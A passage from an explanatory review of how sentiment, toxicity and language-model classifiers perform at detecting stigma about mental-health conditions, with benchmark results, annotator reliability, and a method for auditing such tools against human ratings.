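- uses the name of a condition in a way that is stigmatising in itself, for instance as a metaphor

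To count as stigma, the negative content must be connected to the condition. Anger at a man with depression because he committed an unrelated crime does not count. "People with depression are dangerous" counts, but a text that only discusses or criticises stigma, such as "Films often portray people with depression as dangerous", does not.

A report of a particular incident counts as stigma if the passage itself shows the stigmatising words or treatment. "My boss fired me when he found out about my depression" would probably count as experienced stigma. In 38 of the 87 stigmatising texts, the label refers at least partly to experienced stigma, so the label by itself does not mean that the writer is stigmatising anyone.

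### Sentiment, hate speech and toxicity compared with the experts' labels

Baes and colleagues ran four existing classifiers on the texts and compared the results with the experts' verdicts.

| What the classifier rates | Relation to stigma |
|---|---|
| General sentiment | not significant (p = 0.277) |
| Targeted sentiment | not significant (p = 0.306) |
| Hate speech | not significant (p = 0.813) |
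| Toxicity | weak separation (AUC = 0.60) |

For the first three, they used a chi-squared test, which checks whether a classifier's labels are distributed differently in the two groups of texts. The p-value of 0.277 means that if sentiment and stigma were unrelated, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur in about 28 of 100 samples. Researchers usually call a result significant when it would occur in fewer than 5.

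The toxicity classifier gives a score instead of a label. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen stigmatising text higher than a randomly chosen non-stigmatising one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At 0.60, the stigmatising text would score higher in about 60 of 100 such pairs.

The researchers also correlated the toxicity scores with the experts' labels and found no significant relation (r = 0.064, p = 0.169). The AUC suggests there is one, because with groups of 87 and 383 texts, chance alone would produce an AUC this far from 0.5 less than once in 100 samples. The two calculations can disagree because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a few very high scores can dominate a correlation. Toxicity is probably related to stigma in these texts, but far too weakly to identify individual cases.

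### Why the missing association is not proof of independence

A non-significant result can also come from a sample that is too small. If a two-label classifier rated about half of all texts negative, the shares of negative texts in groups of this size would have to differ by about 12 percentage points, such as 60 percent against 48, to be significantly different. The sentiment classifiers have three labels, which makes the threshold slightly higher. The test could have missed a modest link between sentiment and stigma.

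The test of targeted sentiment has another weakness. Baes and colleagues used the classifier to estimate the attitude toward the diagnosis term, such as depression, rather than toward people with the diagnosis. A classifier that rated the attitude toward the people might have come closer to the experts' verdicts.

Mixing expressed and experienced stigma also puts sentiment tools at a disadvantage. Many accounts by people who had been mistreated contain no hostility from the writer, so even a perfect measure of hostility would be counted as failing to detect stigma in them. Repeating the tests with only the 49 texts that purely express stigma would be fairer, although the sample would be even smaller.

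The benchmark also cannot measure how naming a condition affects a score, because every text names one. Like Jigsaw's own bias tests, it would not detect a shift that was the same in every text.

Other studies support the narrower conclusion that tone is a poor measure of stigma. Phutane and colleagues' study included this comment to an autistic person, "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart." Disabled people rated its toxicity at an average of 9.67 out of 10, and GPT-4 rated it 3.80. "Gift" and "smart" are pleasant words, so a method based on a word list would presumably score the comment as positive.

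In *What is Stigma Attributed to?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot interviewed 684 people about Avery, a fictional character with depression. Some participants were unwilling to help Avery, and experts labelled their answers stigmatising. Perspective's toxicity scores for these answers were indistinguishable from those for answers without stigma.

For *SDARE-Bench*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write questions and group conversations about 93 stigmatised characteristics, then removed anything that any of five harmful-content detectors flagged. One detector was the hate-speech classifier that Baes and colleagues tested. The detectors flagged only 67 items, and the finished collection has more than 2,500, including controls without stigma. The researchers designed the texts to avoid overt cues, so the collection shows that carefully worded stigma can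 pass these detectors, but not how often real stigma does.

Toxicity scores are more useful when a collection contains more open abuse. About a third of the ableist comments that Phutane and colleagues collected were explicitly hostile, and Perspective's average score was 3.34 out of 10 for the ableist comments and 1.90 for the others. In the 2026 benchmark, the experts recorded mockery or bullying in only four texts and disgust in a few others, so a toxicity classifier had little to detect.

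### Language models as detectors of stigma

Baes and colleagues also used four language models to classify whether each text contained stigma. The shortest prompt gave only the task. Other versions added Link and Phelan's definition, ten example sentences or both, and the longest also included rules from the annotators' instructions. The table shows how many of the 87 stigmatising texts each model found and how many of the other 383 it wrongly flagged. These counts are calculated from the published rates.

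| Model | Task only | With definition | With definition, examples and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75 found, 192 false alarms | 63 found, 121 false alarms | 65 found, 135 false alarms |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 found, 102 false alarms | 59 found, 97 false alarms | 48 found, 87 false alarms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57 found, 127 false alarms | 47 found, 102 false alarms | 31 found, 47 false alarms |
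| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 found, 82 false alarms | 52 found, 141 false alarms | 43 found, 94 false alarms |

With the shortest prompt, GPT-5.5 found 86 percent of the stigmatising texts, but it flagged 57 percent of all texts, and nearly three quarters of those flags were wrong. At the other extreme, Claude with the full rules found only 36 percent of the stigmatising texts and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the rest.

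Accuracy is a misleading measure here. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 383 of the 470 texts, or 81.5 percent, while the best result from any model was 78.1 percent. That program would be useless, whereas the models had some ability to tell which texts to flag. GPT-5.5 achieved its best balance when given only the ten examples. Its yes-or-no verdicts were then equivalent to an AUC of 0.74, clearly better than the toxicity classifier's 0.60.

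The rules had the largest effect on Claude. With only a definition in the prompt, Claude had 102 false alarms and 40 misses. Adding examples cut the false alarms to 86 and left the misses unchanged. Adding the rules as well cut the false alarms to 47 but raised the misses to 56. For GPT-5.5, adding the rules removed only five false alarms. The models' version of the rules left out stigmatising metaphors, which the annotators' version included, and this may explain a few of the misses.

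Whether Claude's trade-off is good depends on the use. A researcher who reads every flagged text can tolerate false alarms but will never see the texts Claude missed. For a website that hides flagged posts, 47 false alarms alongside 31 correct flags would be far too many.

Claude overestimated stigma most in texts about schizophrenia. With the shortest prompt, it flagged 46 of these 78 texts, although only 22 contained stigma. With the full rules, it flagged 21, but only ten of those flags were correct. For ADHD, where the experts found 13 stigmatising texts, it flagged 21 with the shortest prompt and 11 with the full rules. The word "schizophrenia" may make Claude more likely to flag a text, or the texts about schizophrenia may contain more violence and severe illness. Without a substitution test, these explanations can't be separated.

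Detailed instructions had a different effect in the interview study. Meng and colleagues asked models to label each answer as one of seven kinds of stigma or as no stigma, and the full instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58 to 84 percent without making it overly cautious. Their task was more uniform, though, because every answer concerned the same character, Avery, and responded to one of seven known questions, such as whether the participant would accept someone like Avery as a tenant.

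Baes and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the interview data. It reached 92 percent accuracy on other interview excerpts but only 31 percent on the news and Reddit texts. It flagged 68 percent of the stigmatising texts in this second group and 78 percent of the others, which is worse than random. Opinions about a person with a mental illness were often stigmatising in the interviews, so the model may have learned to flag any evaluative remark about mental illness.

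Generated texts may also be too easy. In the tests by Fong and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly judged whether stigma was present in 89 percent of single questions and 98 percent of group conversations. The newer DeepSeek V4 Flash was right about at most 71 percent of the real news and Reddit texts. These are different models, but stigma that a language model adds on instruction is also likely to be clearer than stigma in a rambling post. Even on the generated texts, the eight models were much worse at identifying the stereotype involved, averaging 53 percent on single questions and 41 percent on group conversations.

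### Cannabis, schizophrenia and "an excuse"

The models' false alarms often involved bad news about a condition. In one, a Reddit user asked whether using cannabis could lead to schizophrenia. The user reasonably treated schizophrenia as something to avoid and expressed no opinion about people who have it. Models also flagged a news report that linked disruptive classroom behaviour to a youth mental health crisis. Like VADER, they seem to have reacted to unpleasant subjects.

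The misses included a Reddit post about a very strict home. The writer described rules about grades, chores and screen time, and said that their stepfather dismissed their ADHD diagnosis and their mother called it "an excuse". The experts counted this as stigma because the parents treated a real condition as illegitimate. A sentiment tool would probably give the post a low score, but mostly because of the rules and the writer's distress.

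Some of the recorded errors are open to dispute. The experts found no stigma in a Reddit post that described people with borderline personality disorder as lashing out at those closest to them and able to use personal knowledge against them. Some models flagged the post, which is defensible because the first criterion for stigma in the experts' own rules is attributing a negative trait to people with a condition.

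The experts found structural stigma in a post by two autistic adults who feared that a pandemic relief package would overlook disabled people. But a reader could equally say that the two were criticising stigma, and the rules do not count such criticism as stigma. The models that found no stigma may have interpreted the rules differently rather than misunderstood the post.

### How far the experts' labels can be trusted

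The annotators often disagreed too. Before discussing the texts, they gave the same verdict on 66 percent of them, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect. There were only 19 texts in which they independently agreed that stigma was present. Models misjudged the texts that annotators had found easy 24 percent of the time and the hardest ones 51 percent of the time. Many of the models' errors were therefore on texts that trained people also found hard.

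Baes and colleagues conclude that precise rules are essential, but their annotators' agreement figures don't show that the rules helped. When the rules were introduced in the third of four rounds, agreement among all three annotators fell from 62 to 39 percent. A new annotator caused most of the drop by finding stigma in 67 percent of the texts, compared with 30 and 25 percent for the other two. Those two agreed on 68 percent of texts in the round before the rules and 69 percent in the round after. The rules may still have helped, because the texts differed between rounds.

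The choice of texts affects almost every result. Because random sampling found little stigma, the researchers had GPT-5.2 Pro select 350 likely cases and kept 231 for the annotators. If all 231 reached the final benchmark, GPT-5.2 Pro had wrongly selected at least 144 of the benchmark's non-stigmatising texts as likely stigma. This may partly explain the many false alarms from GPT-5.5, which is also an OpenAI model. In the last round, the researchers added texts on which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 disagreed, so at least one of the three was wrong on each of these texts.

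This selection makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary posts. It may also have hidden a link between sentiment and stigma. Texts that GPT-5.2 Pro mistakes for stigma are probably negative, so including many of them makes the non-stigmatising group more negative than usual and closer to the stigmatising one. Because the sample wasn't random, 18.5 percent is not an estimate of how common stigma is online.

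The benchmark is weakest on depression, where only four of 79 texts contain stigma. All four are from Reddit, and none purely expresses stigma towards others, so the benchmark has no clear counterpart to "People with depression are dangerous." It has 13 stigmatising texts about ADHD, five of which purely express stigma. Any claim about how sentiment relates to stigma for either condition would rest on very few posts.

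Seeing the name of the condition beside each text may also have influenced the experts. An expert who expects stigma about schizophrenia may find more of it. Baes and colleagues suggest having people label some texts again with the name hidden or replaced by a neutral word. That would show how much the labels depend on the diagnosis term rather than the rest of the text.

### Ableism towards autistic people

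In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models recognise ableism towards autistic people, using 2,121 sentences from Reddit and four small open models (Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B). Two autistic graduate students helped decide which sentences were ableist, whereas the 2026 benchmark's framework did not directly include the views of people with the conditions.

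The models relied heavily on individual words. They often flagged "aspie", an informal and now disputed term for someone with Asperger's syndrome, even when writers used it for themselves. They almost always flagged slurs, including in sentences that quoted someone else in order to disagree. Larger models can make the same mistake. Phutane and colleagues included a comment that objected to a slur against people with dwarfism, so in the 2026 benchmark's terms it discussed stigma without displaying it. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 out of 10 for ableism, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated it 6.6.

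The models in the two studies made opposite errors with medical language. The larger models in the 2026 benchmark sometimes mistook clinical descriptions for stigma, while the small models in the autism study usually accepted sentences that called autism an illness or a deficit. The studies also used different standards. Rizvi and colleagues counted such sentences as ableist, whereas the psychologists allowed descriptions of symptoms that did not devalue the person. A detector that applied the autism study's standard too literally might flag the name "attention deficit disorder" itself.

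Extra instructions helped the small models very little. Rizvi and colleagues gave them 58 examples of deficit language that people had labelled ableist, but the models still accepted such language. Asking a model to answer as someone very accepting of autistic people also helped little. The study limited explanations to fewer than five words and used much weaker models than GPT-5.5, so it can't show how current models would respond to the same help.

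The sentences came from a collection described in *AUTALIC* (2024), whose annotators agreed only weakly even with their own earlier labels. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), two autistic adults independently labelled 100 random sentences from the collection and disagreed on 52, so a detector that matched one of them perfectly would have been wrong on those 52 according to the other.

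## How an audit can separate stigma from accurate negative content

The studies of diagnosis terms changed different things and used different comparisons, which limits what each can show about stigma.

| Study | What varied | Comparison | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and colleagues | a phrase in place of "he" or "she" | the original sentence | which phrases move a score | whether people would also rate the new sentence lower |
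| Venkit and colleagues | lists of terms in templates and posts | sentences without a term | which tools react to clinical terms | the effect of one diagnosis, or of asthma |
| Mei and colleagues | 93 stigmatised conditions | 29 conditions without stigma | that models complete prompts about the 93 more negatively | whether depression does worse than an illness of similar burden |
| Lin and colleagues | mental illnesses | physical illnesses | that a model links mental illness in particular with women | stigma towards everyone with a diagnosis |
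| Sankar and colleagues | symptoms in a story | a person with everyday troubles | stigmatising remarks in a model's reasoning | the effect of the diagnosis term |
| Glazko and colleagues | CV items that name a condition | the CV without them | that the items cost applicants rank | whether the illness or the advocacy was to blame |
| Panda and colleagues | a disability named in a question | the neutral question | changes in an answer's tone and quality | whether a change in tone is prejudice |
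| Valentine and colleagues | patients' diagnoses | patients with other diagnoses | that notes on schizophrenia have more negative sentences | whether bias or severe illness explains them |
| Baes and colleagues | texts with and without stigma | experts' labels | that tone is a poor guide to stigma | how adding a term changes a score |

None of these studies had people rate the same sentences with and without the diagnosis term, so none could subtract the term's ordinary unpleasantness from its effect on the tool's score. An audit of a single tool can collect these ratings, and can also include a matched condition and real posts.

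### Choosing terms and sentences

An audit should test each name for a condition separately, because a tool may react to a word in the name, such as "deficit", rather than to the condition. For example, it should report separate results for "depression", "clinical depression" and "major depressive disorder", and for "ADHD", "attention deficit disorder" and "attention deficit hyperactivity disorder".

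The audit then puts every name into neutral, recovering, distressing and prejudiced sentences, such as the four about the garden, the remission, the lost job and the claim of danger. Each kind of sentence needs its own comparison. "I have a bicycle and a garden" is a sensible baseline for the neutral sentence, but "bicycle" makes no sense in the remission sentence. "My depression is in remission" should instead score clearly above "My depression is back". The job-loss sentence should score as negative whether it names depression or asthma, and the sentence about danger should count as hostile whichever illness it names. A tool that passes only the neutral test may be ignoring the diagnosis term.

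An audit needs several wordings of each sentence, because small changes in wording can change the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded seven templates that other researchers had used to test sentiment tools for gender bias. One change turned "The situation makes her feel angry" into the equivalent of "She is feeling angry due to the situation". Of the 40 new versions, 13 led to a different verdict: nine lost a significant result, three gained one and one reversed the direction of the bias. Some of these changes are unsurprising, because a result near the threshold of significance can easily cross it, but the reversal is more worrying. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that similarly innocuous changes to two other bias tests altered which models looked most biased.

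A language model's answers can change when a prompt is reworded, and also when the same prompt is repeated. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), asking the same question in five equivalent ways changed the yes-or-no outcome for 17.1 percent of 1,600 combinations of model and statement. On a smaller matched set, three different wordings changed 10.5 percent of outcomes and three identical prompts changed 6.3 percent, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording would have occurred without any rewording. An audit should therefore send some prompts several times unchanged to measure this variation.

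Wording can also affect whether a model gives a score at all. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents. When the researchers reversed the rating scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 61 percent of the questions about intelligence in one setting, up from 10 percent. An audit should therefore count refusals for each diagnosis term, because dropping them could hide that a model refuses more often when a sentence mentions, for example, schizophrenia.

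Using more wordings also makes the result more precise. Suppose the difference between the tool's reaction and people's reaction varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten wordings, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.21, so an average difference of −0.20 could be due to chance. With 100 wordings, the margin is about 0.06. Putting 20 diagnosis terms into ten templates produces 200 sentences, but they cover only ten contexts.

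### Comparing the tool with people

In this invented example, a tool and a group of people rate "I have ___ and a garden" on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Word in the blank | Tool's score | People's rating | Unexplained shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bicycle | 0 | 0 | baseline |
| asthma | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| depression | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The last column is the tool's score shift minus the shift in people's ratings:

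unexplained shift = (tool with term − tool with bicycle) − (people with term − people with bicycle)

For depression, this is −0.40 − (−0.20), or −0.20. People also rate the depression sentence as less pleasant than the bicycle sentence, and their ratings account for half of the gap in the tool's scores. For asthma, people's ratings account for the whole gap.

The asthma result also helps check whether the tool exaggerates all ratings. If it doubled every human rating, it would score depression at −0.40 but asthma at −0.30. Its asthma score matches the human rating, so uniform exaggeration can't explain the depression result. If it had scored asthma at −0.35, both conditions would have an unexplained shift of −0.20, and the tool would be scoring illness in general too negatively.

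Asthma is only one possible match for depression, and it often disrupts people's lives less than severe depression does. Using several conditions, such as migraine and chronic back pain, would make the comparison less dependent on one choice.

This comparison has a precedent in medicine. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone, then asked physicians and language models what care the patient needed. They measured accuracy by how often the answers matched the physicians' majority verdict on the original case. In cases where the rewrite didn't change that majority verdict, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, but rose by 0.8 for the physicians.

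Keeping only the cases where the physicians' majority judgment did not change makes physicians look stable partly because of how the cases were selected. Subtracting the shift in human ratings avoids this problem because it uses every sentence. The medical study never showed a physician two versions of the same case, which is worth copying because a rater who sees the garden sentence with both "asthma" and "depression" may guess the purpose and give them equal ratings out of fairness.

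### From an excess penalty to stigma

The unexplained shift of −0.20 is an excess penalty. The tool marks depression down further than people do, and it doesn't do this to asthma. Several causes other than stigma could produce that result:

- The tool may have learned "depression" partly from financial news. Testing "clinical depression" would help, because that phrase can't mean a slump.
- Its training texts may have contained angry arguments about hospitals or guns that happened to mention mental illness.
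- It may exaggerate moderately bad things but not mildly bad ones. To check this, the audit can include unrelated phrases that people also rate at −0.20, perhaps "a burst pipe". If the tool gives the burst pipe −0.40 as well, the penalty has nothing to do with depression.

Even if none of these explains the penalty, the audit still needs evidence about how the tool treats people. It could, for example, score attitude separately from overall tone. Human raters would judge how good or bad the things reported in each text are, and what attitude the text expresses towards people with the condition. A language model can rate the texts in the same way. "I lost my job because of my depression" should get a low rating for tone and a neutral one for attitude. If the model rates the attitude as hostile, it is misclassifying a report of misfortune as prejudice.

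That error would harm the writer, but it would not show that the model stereotypes people with depression. A more direct test is to ask the model how reliable or dangerous the person in "My neighbour has depression and a garden" seems, then repeat the question with "asthma" in place of "depression". Nothing in the sentence bears on danger, so a higher danger rating for depression would connect the term to a particular stereotype, as Link's 1987 experiment did with human participants. Human ratings are a poor standard for this test because many people hold the same stereotype.

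VADER is a word list, so it can't answer questions like these. An audit of a word list can show that it penalizes diagnosis terms too heavily and how this affects writers, but it can't establish a belief about people with depression.

### Testing real posts

Template sentences can exaggerate an effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how clearly language models' internal numbers separate sentences about different groups. The separation was roughly twice as large for template sentences as for more natural paraphrases. But templates can also hide problems. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) found more bias in Perspective's scores for real comments than in its scores for template sentences. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first study measured models' internal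 numbers and the second measured finished scores, but together they are a good reason to test both kinds of text.

The proportion of real posts that a tool marks negative is a misleading measure. Posts about depression may contain more bad news than posts about asthma, so even a perfect tool would mark more of them negative. A fairer measure is how often the tool marks a post negative when people have labelled it neutral or positive.

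Here is an invented example with 1,000 posts about each condition.

| | Depression | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that people labelled negative | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, marked negative by the tool | 540 | 270 |
| Posts that people labelled neutral or positive | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, marked negative by the tool | 100 | 70 |
| Rate of false alarms | 25% | 10% |
| All posts marked negative by the tool | 640 | 340 |

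The tool marks 64 percent of the depression posts and 34 percent of the asthma posts negative, a gap of 30 points. A perfect tool would mark 60 and 30 percent, which is the same gap. The difference in errors is visible only in the false alarm rates. Among posts that are not negative, the tool marks depression posts negative two and a half times as often as asthma posts.

The rate of false alarms depends on the cutoff, however. Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, proposed five measures that don't. The first three use AUC, the probability that one randomly chosen text scores higher than another. Applied to comments about depression and a toxicity tool, they are:

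- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic with harmless comments that mention depression. A low value means that the tool can't tell them apart.
- **BPSN AUC** compares toxic comments on other subjects with harmless comments that mention depression. A low value means that many harmless comments about depression score above truly toxic ones, so false alarms are likely.
- **BNSP AUC** compares harmless comments on other subjects with toxic comments that mention depression. A low value means that the tool is likely to miss abuse.
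- **The negative average equality gap** compares harmless comments that mention depression with other harmless comments. It is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 0.5 if every comment about depression scores above every other one.
- **The positive average equality gap** does the same for toxic comments.

For a sentiment tool, the auditor has to replace "toxic" with "negative in tone" and reverse the scores so that a higher number means a more negative text.

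An audit needs more than one measure because they can give conflicting results. A uniform rise in the scores of comments about depression would leave the subgroup AUC near 1 but would change the equality gaps. For the word "gay" in Perspective, BPSN AUC on template sentences improved from 0.57 to 0.84 between two versions of the tool, but the negative equality gap barely moved, from 0.48 to 0.47. A gap of 0.47 means that a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored above one without it about 97 percent of the time.

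All five measures can miss a term that makes scores vary more without changing their average, so the audit should also report the spread of the scores.

Labelling the texts takes work. Borkan and colleagues had people record which groups each comment referred to, so that they would also find comments without an obvious keyword, such as one that mentions "antidepressants" but not "depression". But their categories group all psychiatric conditions together, so their data can't be used to test whether schizophrenia fares worse than depression. The 2026 benchmark separates the conditions and includes 75 texts without stigma about depression and 64 about ADHD. An auditor would still have to label the tone of these texts, which are not a random sample.

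### Counting changed decisions

An excess penalty matters to a writer when it changes what happens to a post. In the garden example, a site that treats scores of −0.05 or below as negative would label both the asthma and the depression sentence negative. It would do the same with the human ratings, so the excess penalty changes neither label. A site with a cutoff of −0.30 would flag only the depression sentence, which the human ratings would not have flagged. The audit therefore has to use the site's own cutoff.

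The audit should also count changes in each direction separately, unlike LabelDist, which Venkit and colleagues took from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019). For example, adding "depression" to 500 posts might turn 60 negative and make 10 no longer negative, while adding "asthma" might turn 25 negative and make 10 no longer negative. The site's owner would then see that "depression" turns 35 more posts negative than "asthma" does.

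### Whose ratings count

The audit counts the tool's reaction as accurate to the extent that it matches human ratings, but the raters may share the stigma. If some of them mark down "I have depression and a garden" because depressed people make them uneasy, the human shift grows and the unexplained shift shrinks, reaching zero if the tool copies their prejudice exactly.

Including people with the condition among the raters helps an audit reveal stigma. In the ratings that Phutane and colleagues collected, disabled people gave ableist comments an average of 7.15 out of 10 for ableism, while people without disabilities gave them 6.19. For comments that were not ableist, the averages were 2.23 and 2.25. People without a disability may therefore judge harmless sentences adequately but be too lenient towards prejudiced ones.

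Recruiting raters with relevant experience may not be enough. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) studied 104 people who rated subtly hostile posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. Those with relevant experience found the posts more personally relevant but didn't rate them as significantly more harmful. The average harm rating rose from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale when a chatbot first interviewed raters about their experience. The interview may have brought useful knowledge to mind, or it may have led raters to think the researchers wanted them to find harm. The posts weren't about health, so the result may not apply to depression.

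Raters may also be answering different questions, and written rules reduce this problem. A rule could require them to rate the writer's attitude to people with the condition, not how bad the illness is. But rules also impose one view of what counts as stigma, while the interviews in Munir and colleagues' study lowered agreement between raters. An audit can allow for both problems by giving everyone the same rules and reporting each group's results separately.

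The audit's result can depend on which group sets the standard. Suppose the −0.20 for depression is an average of −0.10 from people with depression and −0.30 from everyone else. The unexplained shift is then −0.30 if people with depression set the standard and −0.10 if everyone else does. Publishing only the average would hide the groups' disagreement about how bad it is to mention depression.

Raters should also work without seeing the tool's score. The clinicians who checked the stigma tags for Sankar and colleagues could see both the tags and the name of the model that had written the reasoning. That is reasonable for checking tags, but showing raters the scores in an audit would pull their ratings towards the scores they are supposed to test.

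For real posts, some raters could see the text with the diagnosis term hidden, as Baes and colleagues suggest for their own benchmark. The human shift for each post is the difference between their ratings and those of raters who saw the term.

### When scores should differ

Some tests of fairness require a tool to give the same score whichever group a sentence names. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, express this as a limit on the difference between the scores of a sentence x and its altered version x′:

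|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

They also point out that some substitutions should change the score, because "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not. The same applies to diagnosis terms. "My boss is completely schizophrenic about deadlines" uses an illness as an insult, while "My boss is completely asthmatic about deadlines" makes little sense.

To avoid such cases, Garg and colleagues concentrated on harmless comments, where equal scores are more often appropriate. They warn that this works less well for sentiment, where there is no such clear division. "My depression is back" and "My bicycle is back" are both harmless, but the first is bad news and the second is good. Comparing the tool's shift with people's shift solves much of this problem, because the audit then tests whether the tool's score changes by the right amount instead of whether it changes at all.

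Forcing equal scores can make a classifier miss toxic comments. When Garg and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier to give nearly the same score to every version of a comment, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. A researcher judged that the name of the group contributed to the toxicity of 27 of the 83. The classifier's overall AUC hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that number would not have noticed the additional misses.

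Correcting a sentiment tool could make it miss signs of distress, as VADER would if its value for "depression" were set to zero. The audit should therefore count missed distress as well as false alarms, and the developer should have to report both after any correction.

### Comparing remedies

Giving diagnosis terms a neutral value is the simplest correction for a word list, but it removes the clue to distress along with the penalty. The nearest equivalent for a trained classifier is to replace every group's name with the same placeholder. Garg and colleagues compared this method with two others.

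| Method | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Average gap for names not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.091 |
| Same placeholder for every name | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.090 |
| Extra training comments with names swapped | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.087 |
| Penalty in training for unequal scores | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.076 |

The placeholder made the scores equal by making the second sentence look toxic too. The penalty for unequal scores worked much better on these sentences, but no method helped much with names missing from its training list. A developer who corrects the scores for "ADHD" therefore can't assume that the scores for "attention deficit disorder" will improve.

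Balancing the training data addresses one likely cause of the problem. Jigsaw added harmless comments about groups whose names appeared too often in toxic ones, and Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's scores before and after. Bias fell for short comments, which had received most of the new data, but changed much less across comments of all lengths. It did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added nothing, such as Black and Asian people. For diagnosis terms, this suggests collecting harmless texts about each condition separately, both short and long. A sentiment classifier would also need posts about recovery, so that it could learn how "in remission" changes the meaning of a sentence without learning to ignore mentions of depression.

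**Targeted sentiment** comes closest to addressing the question of stigma, if the target is people with depression rather than depression itself. The evidence for it is poor so far. Baes and colleagues targeted the condition, and their classifier didn't track stigma. Rerunning it on the same texts with the people as the target would be an easy and useful experiment.

**Explicit instructions** let a user tell a language model what to rate. In the 2026 benchmark, written rules more than halved Claude's false alarms, but it then missed more of the stigma. Instructions can also accidentally change what the model rates, as the instruction to take the patient's viewpoint did in Valentine and colleagues' study of doctors' notes.

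It is less clear how much the prompt's exact wording matters. Phutane and colleagues tried several versions of their prompt over 20 trials and noticed no significant difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent prompts changed which answer language models preferred in 5 of 20 cases. Ratings averaged over many trials may be steady even when individual verdicts are not, and a moderator usually acts on individual verdicts. The audit should therefore test the exact prompt the site will use and repeat the test whenever the prompt or model changes.

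**Not using sentiment** is the best choice when the user wants to know something else. A clinic looking for distress can ask a model about distress and compare the answers with clinicians' judgements. A researcher studying prejudice can have people label a sample for prejudice. A forum that wants to remove abuse needs a definition of abuse that excludes sad posts about depression. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that disabled people should help decide what a correction is meant to achieve. Their input matters here because a missed insult and a wrongly hidden post harm different people, and no error measure can determine which harm is worse.

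Many sites will soon have to make this choice, because Perspective is closing and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another service. Until then, a site can use Perspective to score a sample of its own comments, including versions with the diagnosis terms changed, and keep the scores to compare with its replacement's.
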